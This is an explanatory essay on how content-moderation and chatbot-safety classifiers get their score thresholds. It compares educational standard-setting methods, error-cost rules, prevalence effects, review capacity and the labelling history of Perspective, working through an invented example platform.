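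Bookmark suits severity scores better than probability scores, because severity scores order the posts so that they get worse as the panellist reads on. Probability scores order them by the classifier's confidence that they are harmful, so a vicious post in unfamiliar slang can get a low score and appear near the front.

### Contrasting groups and the choice of certainty

Suppose a contrasting-groups panel sorts posts into violating and acceptable, and its verdicts match the figures for the invented platform. The panel would then judge 21.4% of posts scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 to be violations, 53.1% of those between 0.7 and 0.9, and 93.5% of those at 0.9 or above.

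A platform that acts when a post is more likely than not to break the rule will set its threshold at 0.7. A platform that requires a two-in-three chance will set it at 0.9, because posts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 break the rule less often than that. The panel's verdicts are the same in both cases, so only the certainty the platform requires determines whether it acts on the 941 posts in that range, 500 of which break the rule.

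Wide bands exaggerate the gap between the two thresholds, but the organisers still have to choose one. If they plot each share at the middle of its band and join the points with straight lines, the share reaches 50% at about 0.78 and two thirds at about 0.85.

Ratings from real people show the same sensitivity. One of the ten questions that Kennedy and colleagues asked was whether the comment was hate speech. In their model, a rater of average strictness has a 50% chance of saying yes at a score of 0.86 and a two-thirds chance at 0.86 + ln 2, or about 1.55. Their published examples of bias (0.90), hostility (1.18) and dehumanisation (1.51) would all count as hate speech if the threshold were the first score, but not if it were the second. Only the examples of violence (2.55) and genocide (2.69) are above both. The researchers propose thresholds between the levels of their scale, but they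 don't describe a panel that chose them.

### Body of Work

On a platform, an account's recent posts or an entire chatbot conversation is the closest equivalent to a student's whole set of answers. Judging this material together suits decisions such as whether to suspend an account, and it gives panellists context that a score for a single post leaves out. But the platform then needs one score for all of it. Averaging the individual scores hides a single threat among forty friendly posts, while using the highest score treats one bad post the same as repeated ones.

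The method's two rounds are also useful for single posts. Suppose that in the first round the panel agrees on almost every post scoring below 0.5 or above 0.9. In the second round it reads forty posts from the disputed range, ten from each tenth of the scale. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, it judges 1, 3, 4 and 7 posts to be violations. The share of violations is 40% at the middle of the third group and 70% at the middle of the fourth, so it reaches 50% at a score of about 0.78, which becomes the threshold. With samples this small, one more violation in the third group would move the threshold to 0.75.

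### Hofstee with the diagonal reversed

Hofstee's compromise takes the least work, since panellists only state the lowest and highest values they would accept. Suppose these average 0.5 and 0.9 for the threshold, and 0.5% and 3% for the share of all posts flagged.

On a test, the failure rate rises with the cut score, and Hofstee's diagonal slopes down across that curve. A higher harm threshold flags fewer posts, so here the curve falls and the diagonal has to rise, from (0.5, 0.5%) to (0.9, 3%). Its height at a threshold *t* is 0.5 + 6.25(*t* − 0.5) per cent. At 0.7 its height is 1.75%, close to the 1.69% of posts that the classifier flags, so the diagonal and the curve cross at about 0.70. If the organisers drew the diagonal in the usual direction, it would cross the curve twice, at about 0.68 and 0.74, and they would have no reason to prefer either threshold.

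The method does not check whether the flagged posts break the rule, and its result changes with the amount of abuse. *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* illustrates the equivalent effect in exams by applying the method at three levels of difficulty. If a harassment campaign doubled the platform's flag rate at every threshold, the result would rise to about 0.80, making the platform most lenient when there was most harassment to remove.

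Here is what each result would mean for the platform's 98,000 acceptable posts and 2,000 violations, again assuming posts are spread evenly within each band.

| Method | Threshold | Acceptable posts flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmark | 0.66 | 784 | 720 |
| Hofstee | 0.70 | 490 | 800 |
| Contrasting groups, more likely than not | 0.70 | 490 | 800 |
| Body of Work, applied to posts | 0.78 | 314 | 1,000 |
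| Contrasting groups, two chances in three | 0.90 | 49 | 1,300 |

The Hofstee method and the more lenient standard of proof agree only because of the invented numbers. A panel with enough reviewers for only 1% of posts would have set different limits.

### Rare violations and changing content

Exam organisers can usually find plenty of people who meet the standard and plenty who don't, but violating posts are much scarcer. Kennedy and colleagues put hate speech at under 1% of online comments. On the invented platform, a random sample would need 5,000 posts to include 100 violations, the number Zieky and Perie suggest for each group.

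Sampling by score is more efficient. If the organisers take 200 posts at random from each of the five bands, the 1,000 posts will include about 350 violations, and the share of violations within each band will still be right on average. The workload is manageable. Kennedy and colleagues' raters took a median of 49 minutes to answer the full set of questions on 26 comments. At that pace, twelve panellists working about eight hours each could give every post three verdicts.

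Sampling by verdict is a serious mistake, and an easy one to make with a ready-made dataset. A sample that is half violations distorts the panel's shares, just as it distorts calibration, and raises the share between 0.3 and 0.5 from 6.4% to 77%. Both standards of proof then give a threshold of 0.3, and the platform flags 4,900 acceptable posts.

Content also changes after the panel finishes its ratings, partly because users adapt to the filter. Kennedy and colleagues mention extremists who use sarcasm and coded language to evade moderators. They collected their comments in 2019, so the data contain none of the racist nicknames for COVID-19 that appeared a year later. As a partial remedy, they use a dictionary of slurs that they can update without relabelling anything.

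Suppose users of the invented platform learn to respell an insult, and the scores of 200 violations drop from above 0.9 to below 0.5. The rule hasn't changed and the panel would judge those posts as before, but recall at a threshold of 0.7 falls from 60% to 50%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those posts would also flag a great many acceptable ones. Retraining the classifier is the better fix, but it changes the scores, so the threshold the panel chose no longer has a clear meaning.

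Research on essay marking illustrates how badly a threshold set for one scorer can work for another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied a fixed threshold of 4 out of 6 to school essays scored by several language models. Depending on the model, between 11% and 86% of all the essays failed even though a trained human marker had passed them. With a second human marker, the figure was 4%. On another set of essays, the researchers adjusted a very strict model's scores by a constant amount calculated from 100 essays. Wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10% of all essays, but another 16% now passed wrongly. A platform that replaces its classifier should therefore have a panel judge posts scored by the new one, rather than just shift the old threshold.

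### Circular labels

A contrasting-groups study compares harm scores with the panel's verdicts, so it is informative only if those verdicts are independent of the classifier. Often they won't be, because the people who know the rule best are the platform's moderators, and the classifier may well have been trained on their past decisions. Even a new panel may work from the same guidelines as the people who labelled the training data.

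Suppose the moderators have been treating reclaimed slurs as harassment, although the written rule allows them. The classifier has learned to give such posts high scores, and a panel of moderators confirms that they are violations, so the panel's figures show no sign of a problem. Outsiders who apply the written rule might clear 200 of the 500 supposed violations scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and 100 of the 700 scored above 0.9. The share of posts counted as violations would then fall to 32% in the lower range and 80% in the upper, and a "more likely than not" standard would put the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.7.

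Outsiders sometimes disagree with a classifier this much. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* reports that only half of survey participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective had rated it 90% likely to be. On the "more likely than not" standard, a panel drawn from those participants would set a threshold of about 0.9. The participants and Perspective's raters may have had different ideas of toxicity, so the result doesn't prove that the raters were wrong. But a panel drawn from Perspective's own raters could not have revealed the difference.

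If a platform only wants to apply its moderators' existing practice more consistently, their verdicts are the right ones to use, as long as nobody presents the resulting agreement as evidence that the practice follows the rule.

### Cuts from a rubric and cuts fitted to labels

The vendor Moderation API has a "Calibrate" button that does something similar to the contrasting-groups method. It collects items that a customer's moderators have already allowed or rejected, and suggests the thresholds that agree best with those decisions. Counting every disagreement equally amounts to applying the "more likely than not" standard, even if the customer hasn't considered whether to use it. The tool also uses only items that reached the review queue. On the invented platform, with a queue from 0.5 to 0.9, it would miss the 400 violations that score below 0.5 and the 49 acceptable posts removed automatically.

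A platform could instead take its cuts from the wording of a severity rubric. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric cuts with cuts fitted to labelled data, using a classifier that scores chatbot prompts and responses for risk from 0 to 100. The rubric divides the scale into five equal tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy allows only benign content, with a cut at 20. A moderate policy also allows low-risk content, with a cut at 40, and a loose one allows moderate risk too, with a cut at 60. To fit a cut, the researchers searched the whole scale for the value with the highest F1 on a labelled validation set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, given here as a percentage.

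| Policy | Rubric cut | Prompts: F1 with rubric cut | Prompts: F1 with fitted cut | Responses: F1 with rubric cut | Responses: F1 with fitted cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Moderate | 40 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Loose | 60 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 82.4 |

Fitting the threshold gained only about a point and a half on average over taking it from the rubric, and it did slightly worse under the moderate policy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to derive a threshold from a written standard, but training had already tied the scores to one of the rubric's thresholds. A language model graded the training items against the rubric, and the researchers then rescaled its grades to 0–40 for items the source dataset had labelled safe and 40–100 for those it had labelled unsafe.

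The rescaling makes 40 a natural threshold between safe and unsafe items, but it moves some items to the wrong side of the other two thresholds. An unsafe item graded 50, which is moderate on the rubric, becomes 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so the loose policy wrongly blocks it. A safe item graded 30 becomes 0.4 × 30 = 12, so the strict policy wrongly allows it. This is probably why fitting helped only under the strict and loose policies.

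The test labels aren't fully independent either. Ding and colleagues used the same rubric prompts to draft labels for the test items, which human annotators then checked. The language model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so the humans often overruled it. But people are more likely to choose a label when it is suggested to them with reasons than when they label an item unaided. The results show that the rubric's cuts recover the rubric's own categories fairly well, but not whether an independent panel would draw the lines in the same places.

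Some of the fitted cuts for other developers' classifiers look like failures. Half the test items are harmful under the strict policy, so a classifier that flagged everything would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.67. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.67 with its fitted strict cuts, on both prompts and responses. WildGuard, another open classifier, scored 54.55 on responses under the moderate policy, exactly what flagging everything would score when 37.5% of items are harmful. It had scored 77.54 with its original yes-or-no verdicts. The search for the best F1 had apparently produced cuts that flagged every item, which a panel would have rejected at once if it had seen the flag rate.

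*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a rubric whose threshold is set in a separate document, so that the industry consortium MLCommons can revise either one without changing the other. Annotators grade a chatbot's response from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", which is how far it treats hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and on "enablement", which is how far it helps somebody carry out that behaviour. For most hazards, a response is a violation if either grade is 2, but for privacy and sexual content only the enablement grade counts.

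This rule avoids the problem with totals. A response that condemns a crime and then gives working instructions scores 0 and 2, while one that offers neutral background scores 1 and 1. Both add up to 2, but only the first is a violation.

MLCommons also varies its strictness through the grading instructions, while keeping the cut at 2. For child sexual exploitation, annotators make no exception for fiction and don't assume a benign purpose, so a text can get a higher grade than similar material would under another hazard. For hate and defamation, where the content itself does the harm, a complete piece that is ready to post can get a 2 for enablement even if it contains no instructions. With only three grades, the strictness of the cut depends almost entirely on how the rubric describes a 2, and Maple and colleagues report no panel study to support that description. A panel could test it by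 sorting responses graded 1 and 2, with the grades hidden, into those a chatbot may give and those it may not.

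## Setting a threshold from error costs and target rates

A contrasting-groups panel can estimate the probability that a post at each score breaks the rule, but somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be before the platform acts. In decision theory, that minimum depends on the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Engineers seldom state those costs and tend to choose a threshold by a rule of thumb, such as maximizing F1 or fixing the false positive rate, but every such rule implies a view about the costs.

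### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, or miss. Flagging the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the post alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when the first is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

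*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) derived the rule in a general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The costs need not be in money, and only their ratio matters, since doubling both leaves the fraction unchanged. Zieky and Perie's 67% point for exams is what the same formula gives with costs of 2 and 1.

The invented platform has 2,000 violations in 100,000 posts, and the rule flags every score band where the share of violations is at least the required probability.

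| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Flag if the chance of a violation is at least | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1/5 | 83.3% | 0.9 |

The weighted error totals confirm the second row. If each false positive counts as 1 and each miss as 5, a threshold of 0.5 produces a total of 3,960, from 1,960 false positives and 400 misses. The total is 5,900 at 0.3, 4,490 at 0.7 and 6,549 at 0.9.

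The rule can also be applied in reverse, starting from a threshold and finding the cost ratios that would justify it. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 400 more violations but adds 1,470 false positives, so it is worth doing only if a miss costs at least 3.7 times as much as a false positive. Repeating this calculation for each step gives the range of cost ratios for each threshold. The last column shows the ranges with violations making up 10% of posts, assuming that the added violations have the same spread of scores as the original ones.

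| Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false positives, at 2% prevalence | At 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.7 to 466 | 2.7 to 86 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 to 14.7 | 0.68 to 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 to 3.7 | 0.16 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 to 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

### Calibration and prevalence

The formula needs probabilities, and this platform's scores aren't calibrated. An engineer who applied the 16.7% directly to the scores would flag everything above 0.167 and get well over 4,900 false positives. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. A simple alternative, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls thresholding, is to try every candidate threshold on labelled data,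 add up the error costs for each, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This requires only that the labelled data have the same mix of content as the platform.

The same score indicates a higher chance of a violation when violations are more common. When they go from 2% to 10% of posts, the odds that any given post is a violation rise by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. A post that used to have a 15.5% chance of breaking the rule now has a 50% chance. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes how to adjust for this by lowering the threshold while keeping the error costs the same. If a miss counts as five times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold on the invented platform drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The platform should therefore be stricter during a harassment campaign, whereas Hofstee's method made it more lenient.

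The rules that engineers use in place of stated costs respond to the same campaign in quite different ways.

| Rule | Threshold at 2% prevalence | At 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated costs, a miss five times as bad | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Default of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest F1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Youden's index | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Precision of at least 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At most 0.5% of acceptable posts flagged | 0.7 | 0.7 |
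| Capacity to review 1,690 posts | 0.7 | Above 0.9 |

### The default of 0.5 and the highest F1

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so, as Elkan points out, they implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. That is correct if a miss and a false positive are equally bad. If the score is uncalibrated, the same threshold can imply that one error is worse than the other. At 2% prevalence, a threshold of 0.5 on the invented platform makes sense only if a miss is between 3.7 and 14.7 times as bad as a false positive. At 10% prevalence, the range for the same threshold is 0.68 to 2.7.

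Maximising F1 takes both misses and false positives into account, and it implies a relative weight for them. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. On the invented platform, the highest F1 is 0.65, at a score threshold of 0.7. Maximising F1 there means flagging any post with at least a 32.5% chance of being a violation, which treats a miss as about 2.1 times as bad as a false positive.

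When a classifier is tuned for F1, the probability required to flag a post is half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, that probability can't exceed 50%, so no one who tunes for F1 can treat a wrongful removal as worse than a miss. The weight given to a miss also depends on the quality of the classifier. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10% and a miss counts as much as nine false positives, whereas with a perfect classifier it counts as much as one. There is no moral reason why missing harassment should matter more when the classifier is worse. A classifier that can't tell the posts apart gets its best F1 by flagging all of them, which explains the fitted thresholds in the *FlexGuard* tests that apparently flagged every item.

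Lipton and colleagues also show that the decision on one item depends on the rest of the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive passes the threshold if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, it would need a chance above 33%. A user whose post was removed under such a rule could fairly complain that the decision depended on other people's posts.

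### Youden's index and refining a panel's cut score

Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, is recall plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of acceptable items that the classifier doesn't flag. W. J. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats misses and false positives as equally undesirable and doesn't depend on how common the disease is. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the first claim holds only when half the population has the disease. In general, the index weights a miss relative to a false positive by (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, so the same threshold implies a weight of 49 at 2% prevalence and 9 at 10%.

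The ratio becomes extreme for content as rare as hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on one day in September 2022. At that rate, maximising Youden's index would mean accepting up to 344 wrongly flagged tweets to catch one more hateful one. Smits thinks this is reasonable for a medical screening test, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. By the same reasoning, it could suit a first filter that passes posts to a closer check, but it would hardly suit automatic removal.

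AI developers also use Youden's index. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses it to pick thresholds for classifiers that guard chatbots, and adds a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This treats a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm, so one strange or mislabelled example can determine the threshold. A less strict approach is to require a minimum recall. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) sets a threshold for each policy so that a language model can clear harmless comments before human review while keeping 95% or 99% of the violations. The share of comments it could clear varied more between policies at 99% than at 95%, possibly because of labelling errors.

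In educational testing, ROC analysis can be used to adjust a cut score after a panel has set it. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible cut. *Health-Related Motor Testing of Children in Primary School* describes the method as an extension of contrasting groups in which the analyst can weight the two errors. *Using ROC Analysis to Refine Cut Scores Following a Standard Setting Process* (2024) simulated answers to 40 items from examinees with four different spreads of ability, varied the proportion who deserved to pass and the cost ratio, and used Youden's index to find the best cut. Raising the cut score improved classification when few examinees deserved to pass, and lowering it helped when most did. The best cut also fell as the cost ratio between false negatives and false positives rose, as the cost formula would predict if a false negative means failing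 someone who should pass.

The best cut also tended to drift towards the most common level of ability. That is harder to defend, because the most common level depends on who sat the exam and not on what the job requires. The method fits a harm classifier more naturally, where it can turn a panel's verdicts into a threshold with a stated cost ratio.

### A fixed precision, and several thresholds at once

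A platform may decide that at least 70% of the posts it flags must be violations. On the invented platform, that target gives a threshold of 0.7. But only about half of the posts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 break the rule, so the platform often acts on about 50% certainty when a manager may think it acts on 70%.

When prevalence rises to 10%, the same target allows a threshold of 0.5. False positives rise from 490 to 1,800 even though there are fewer acceptable posts, and the target is still met. Stated costs would also lower the threshold, but the target doesn't establish how far it should move, because the cost ratio implied by "70% precision" depends on how the scores are spread.

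Many moderation policies combine several classifiers, each with its own threshold. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of tuning these thresholds together. Its example is a platform for children that blocks an image if it contains a child and either a weapon or violence. A vendor supplies a score for each of the three, the platform writes the rule that combines them, and the method searches for the thresholds that catch the most harmful content at a required precision. It converts each score to a rank to make differently scaled scores comparable, then adjusts all the thresholds in small steps, with a heavy penalty for missing the required precision. This takes a few seconds and requires no retraining.

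Son and colleagues tested joint tuning of thresholds on Korean hate speech with nine categories, removing a post if any category's score passed its threshold. At a required precision of 90%, joint tuning reached a recall of up to 94.4%, compared with 90.7% when every threshold was set to 0.5 and 67.3% for a simpler search that chose the best threshold for each category in turn. At a required precision of 95%, the default of 0.5 missed the precision target. On 23,596 moderated samples from Azar, a live social app, joint tuning at 98.5% precision raised recall by a relative 6.5% over thresholds set by the company's own experts.

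The gain comes from applying one error allowance to all the categories together. A category with a weak classifier gets a high threshold, so that its false positives don't use up the allowance. This implicitly treats a missed post as equally bad in every category. If the classifier for threats is the weak one, the optimiser may set its threshold so high that few threats are caught, in order to catch more swearing.

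Later systems have made thresholds easier to change. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a customer send a list of categories and a sensitivity threshold with each request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) searches three thresholds together in steps of 0.01, two for the user's request and one for reviewing the answer. With a fixed limit on refusals, the jointly chosen thresholds cut the share of unsafe prompts answered to 3.9% across the paper's test sets, while 3% of requests were reviewed. The paper calls the gains modest, and its main result comes from choosing and testing the thresholds on the same data, which overstates how well any tuned threshold performs.

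### A fixed rate on live traffic

AI companies often start from the number of harmless requests they are willing to refuse. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that the first generation raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next generation, based on a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything.

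The two rates aren't quite comparable. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic, much closer to the new system's 0.05% than to the original 0.38%. They had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so some of the improvement may come from the thresholds rather than better classifiers. The gap between 0.1% and 0.073% also shows that a rate set on one collection of text may not hold on another. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts everything flagged, which would include any real attempts to get harmful content.

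A company that sets a target rate decides how much it will annoy its users, then gets as much safety as that limit allows. To work out the cost ratio this implies, it needs to know how many real attempts there are. Suppose the classifier flags 500 requests per million, and one of those 500 is a real attempt. Running the classifier is then worthwhile only if missing that attempt would be at least 499 times as bad as refusing a harmless question. For weapons capable of mass casualties, most people would accept a far higher ratio.

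An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found false-positive rates of 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, and 1.5% on those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam. A chemist may therefore be refused often by a system that rarely refuses other users.

Engineers have to choose whether to limit the share of *acceptable* posts flagged or the share of *all* posts flagged. With the first limit, the threshold doesn't change with the prevalence of harassment. On the invented platform, a fivefold rise in harassment leaves the threshold at 0.7 and increases misses from 800 to 4,000. The share of all posts flagged is easier to measure because it needs no labels, but if harassment rises, the threshold has to rise too to keep flags within the limit.

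Small errors in the false-positive rate matter at scale. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. When a threshold is tuned on a validation set, the rate can easily drift by that much. The paper tests conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of known examples. This controls the error rate even with a limited sample, provided that new messages resemble those examples.

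### What reviewers have time for

If people review flagged posts, the cost rule gives two thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5, and reviewers are always right. The platform should leave a post up if the chance that it is a violation is below 10%, remove it automatically above 50%, and send anything in between to a reviewer. On the invented platform, the 1,870 posts scoring from 0.5 up to 0.7 go to review.

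The number of reviewers is often set before the threshold. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review system. In its example, moving one queue to the Texas office raises the share of reviewers' time in use there from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait from 189 seconds to 1,343. A slightly lower threshold can therefore cause long delays for every post in the queue by sending more posts to review. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) explains that Facebook's queues rank posts by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes, rather than simply by score.

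Setting the threshold by review capacity is the worst of these rules when prevalence rises. With time for 1,690 reviews, the hypothetical platform can check every post that scores above 0.7 and catch 60% of violations. At 10% prevalence, 3,545 posts score above 0.9, and the same number of reviews catches about 17% of violations. Reviewers run out of time before reaching posts that are almost 99% likely to break the rule. If this threshold reflected a judgment about costs, it would imply that one false positive is worse than 70 misses, which is implausible.

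Tonneau and colleagues used 540,000 labelled tweets to test how far staffing limits moderation. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, but half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers working down from the highest score would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. In their simulation, as many moderators as Twitter had reported could prevent only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after posting, and engagement is only a stand-in for how many people saw a tweet. Still, it suggests that the person who sets the moderation budget has more influence over the effective threshold than the engineer who sets the score cutoff.

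### Costs that fall on different people

All of this assumes that the two errors can be measured on one scale. That assumption is open to a serious objection, because silencing a speaker with a false positive and exposing someone else to abuse with a miss are different kinds of harm, and no market prices either. The company choosing the threshold also suffers little of either harm. Tonneau and colleagues describe hate speech as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the business that allows it. A ratio of error costs taken from a platform's own financial accounts would leave out most of that harm.

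In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) tried to measure both kinds of error in a common unit by surveying social media users. Participants saw decisions by a fictional platform and gave any number they liked for how strongly they agreed or disagreed. After rescaling, misses averaged −28.1 and false positives −16.7, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, which puts the threshold at a probability of 37%. (In their discussion, Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users mind wrongful moderation more, which contradicts these figures.) But participants also valued correct decisions, at 36.3 for leaving an acceptable post alone and 18.2 for catching a hateful one. If those values count, the loss from wrongly flagging a post is the drop from 36.3 to −16.7, and the loss from a miss is the drop from 18.2 to −28.1. The threshold then rises to 53%, so the same answers can support a threshold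 below or above even odds.

The usual reply to the objection is that choosing any threshold already involves comparing the costs, since, as Smits points out, any cut-off is optimal for some cost ratio, whether or not anyone has stated it. If the invented platform removes posts at 0.7, it acts as if a miss were between 0.88 and 3.7 times as bad as a false positive. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Applying his ratio means removing a post only if the probability that it is harmful is at least 10/11, which requires a threshold of 0.9 on the same platform. Smits adds that a rough idea of which error is worse is often enough. On this platform, anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false positive, but less than three times as bad, would choose 0.7.

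The reply is right that every threshold implies a ratio of error costs. Calculating that ratio is an easy way to test a threshold, because it may turn out to be one that nobody would defend. But the ratio doesn't show that anybody holds the implied view or had the authority to impose it. A total cost also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If all 490 false positives at a threshold of 0.7 came from speakers of one dialect, the total would be the same as if they came from users across the whole platform.

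## Whose judgments a threshold rests on

When a news site rejects every reader comment that Perspective scores above 0.8, its editors have at most chosen that threshold, and they may only have kept a default. Staff at Jigsaw had already decided what the score should measure, paid raters had decided which comments were examples of it, and a software developer had suggested 0.8. The commenters and the people they insult usually had no say.

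### Writing the definition

Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Conversation AI and women targeted in Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The group concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. This probably explains why Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion.

That premise is disputed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. They also cite a finding that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter. They argue that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others. Jigsaw could still be right about the people under attack, who may leave while others stay. Someone therefore has to decide which people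 "likely to make people leave" refers to.

Jigsaw published this definition, along with one-sentence definitions of narrower attributes such as insult and threat, but it didn't explain how they relate to toxicity, so readers have to infer that themselves. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, who used "toxic" to describe an exchange, a person or a whole group. A moderator from Mexico associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only as a description of romantic relationships.

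### Labelling the examples

The crowd workers who rated comments for Perspective received the definition and eight examples. Jigsaw first tested them on comments that already had a "correct" rating, so someone else's judgment helped determine who could rate. The raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw then merged the ratings of each comment into a single label, which reflects how divided the raters were but not which of them disagreed.

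ModsysML, a software project that keeps a copy of Jigsaw's documentation, reports three to ten raters per comment, whereas Rieder and Skop report at least ten. The label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If one rater changes their mind, the label moves by 0.1 when there are ten raters, but it can move from 0.67 to 0.33 when there are three.

Jigsaw also had too few forum comments in some languages, so it machine-translated English comments that raters had already labelled. Scores for comments in those languages therefore depend partly on how raters reacted to comments in English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, though they can't say what caused the gap.

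The labelling instructions are partly public, but Jigsaw didn't document who the raters were. Researchers have shown that Perspective flags African-American English too often, but without that record they can't tell whether the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments caused this. For one public dataset, however, Jigsaw released the individual ratings of almost 9,000 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, so anyone can see how much the raters disagreed about a comment.

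Some of Perspective's other scores are based on the judgments of a very different group, the moderators at The New York Times. The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, along with the moderators' reasons for rejecting comments. Jigsaw used these to train eight models, including one that predicts how likely a moderator would be to reject a comment. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried only the tag "inflammatory", and that the moderators would have used finer tags if they had known how the tags would be used. Other news outlets adopted the rejection score to promote good discussion. Their readers therefore had to meet a standard that moderators at one American newspaper had improvised while reviewing thousands of comments by hand.

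Jigsaw's staff also chose which 51 identity terms to test and correct when they tried to stop the model from treating words like "gay" as toxic in themselves. Rieder and Skop point out that the list covers ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability, but not class.

### Choosing the number

Jigsaw let its customers set the threshold but gave them advice, which is preserved in ModsysML's copy. It suggested that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. It recommended that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, and that developers removing toxic text from training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Jigsaw also advised against fully automated moderation.

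Many newsrooms used Perspective through Coral, an open-source commenting system with nearly 50 publishers as customers in 2021. Coral's default threshold is 0.8, and according to its setup guide, the software rejects comments that score higher. Newsrooms can change the threshold, but those that don't are using the one Coral chose. Andrew Losowsky, who ran Coral, told Rieder and Skop that the aim was to assist human moderators and to warn people before they posted. That aim is closer to Jigsaw's advice than the automatic rejection described in the setup guide.

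Hartmann and colleagues found that studies turned Perspective scores into yes-or-no labels at improvised cutoffs such as 0.7, often without reporting the cutoff. Other researchers then trained and tested classifiers on those labels, so a cutoff picked for convenience helped determine what counted as toxic.

### What the vendor decides and what the customer can change

OpenAI tells developers to use its moderation results to enforce their own policies, but the scores estimate the chance that a post violates OpenAI's policies. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.6 is therefore choosing how sure to be that a post breaks OpenAI's rule before acting on it. If the developer's own rule is different, changing the threshold won't make the scores show how likely a post is to break it.

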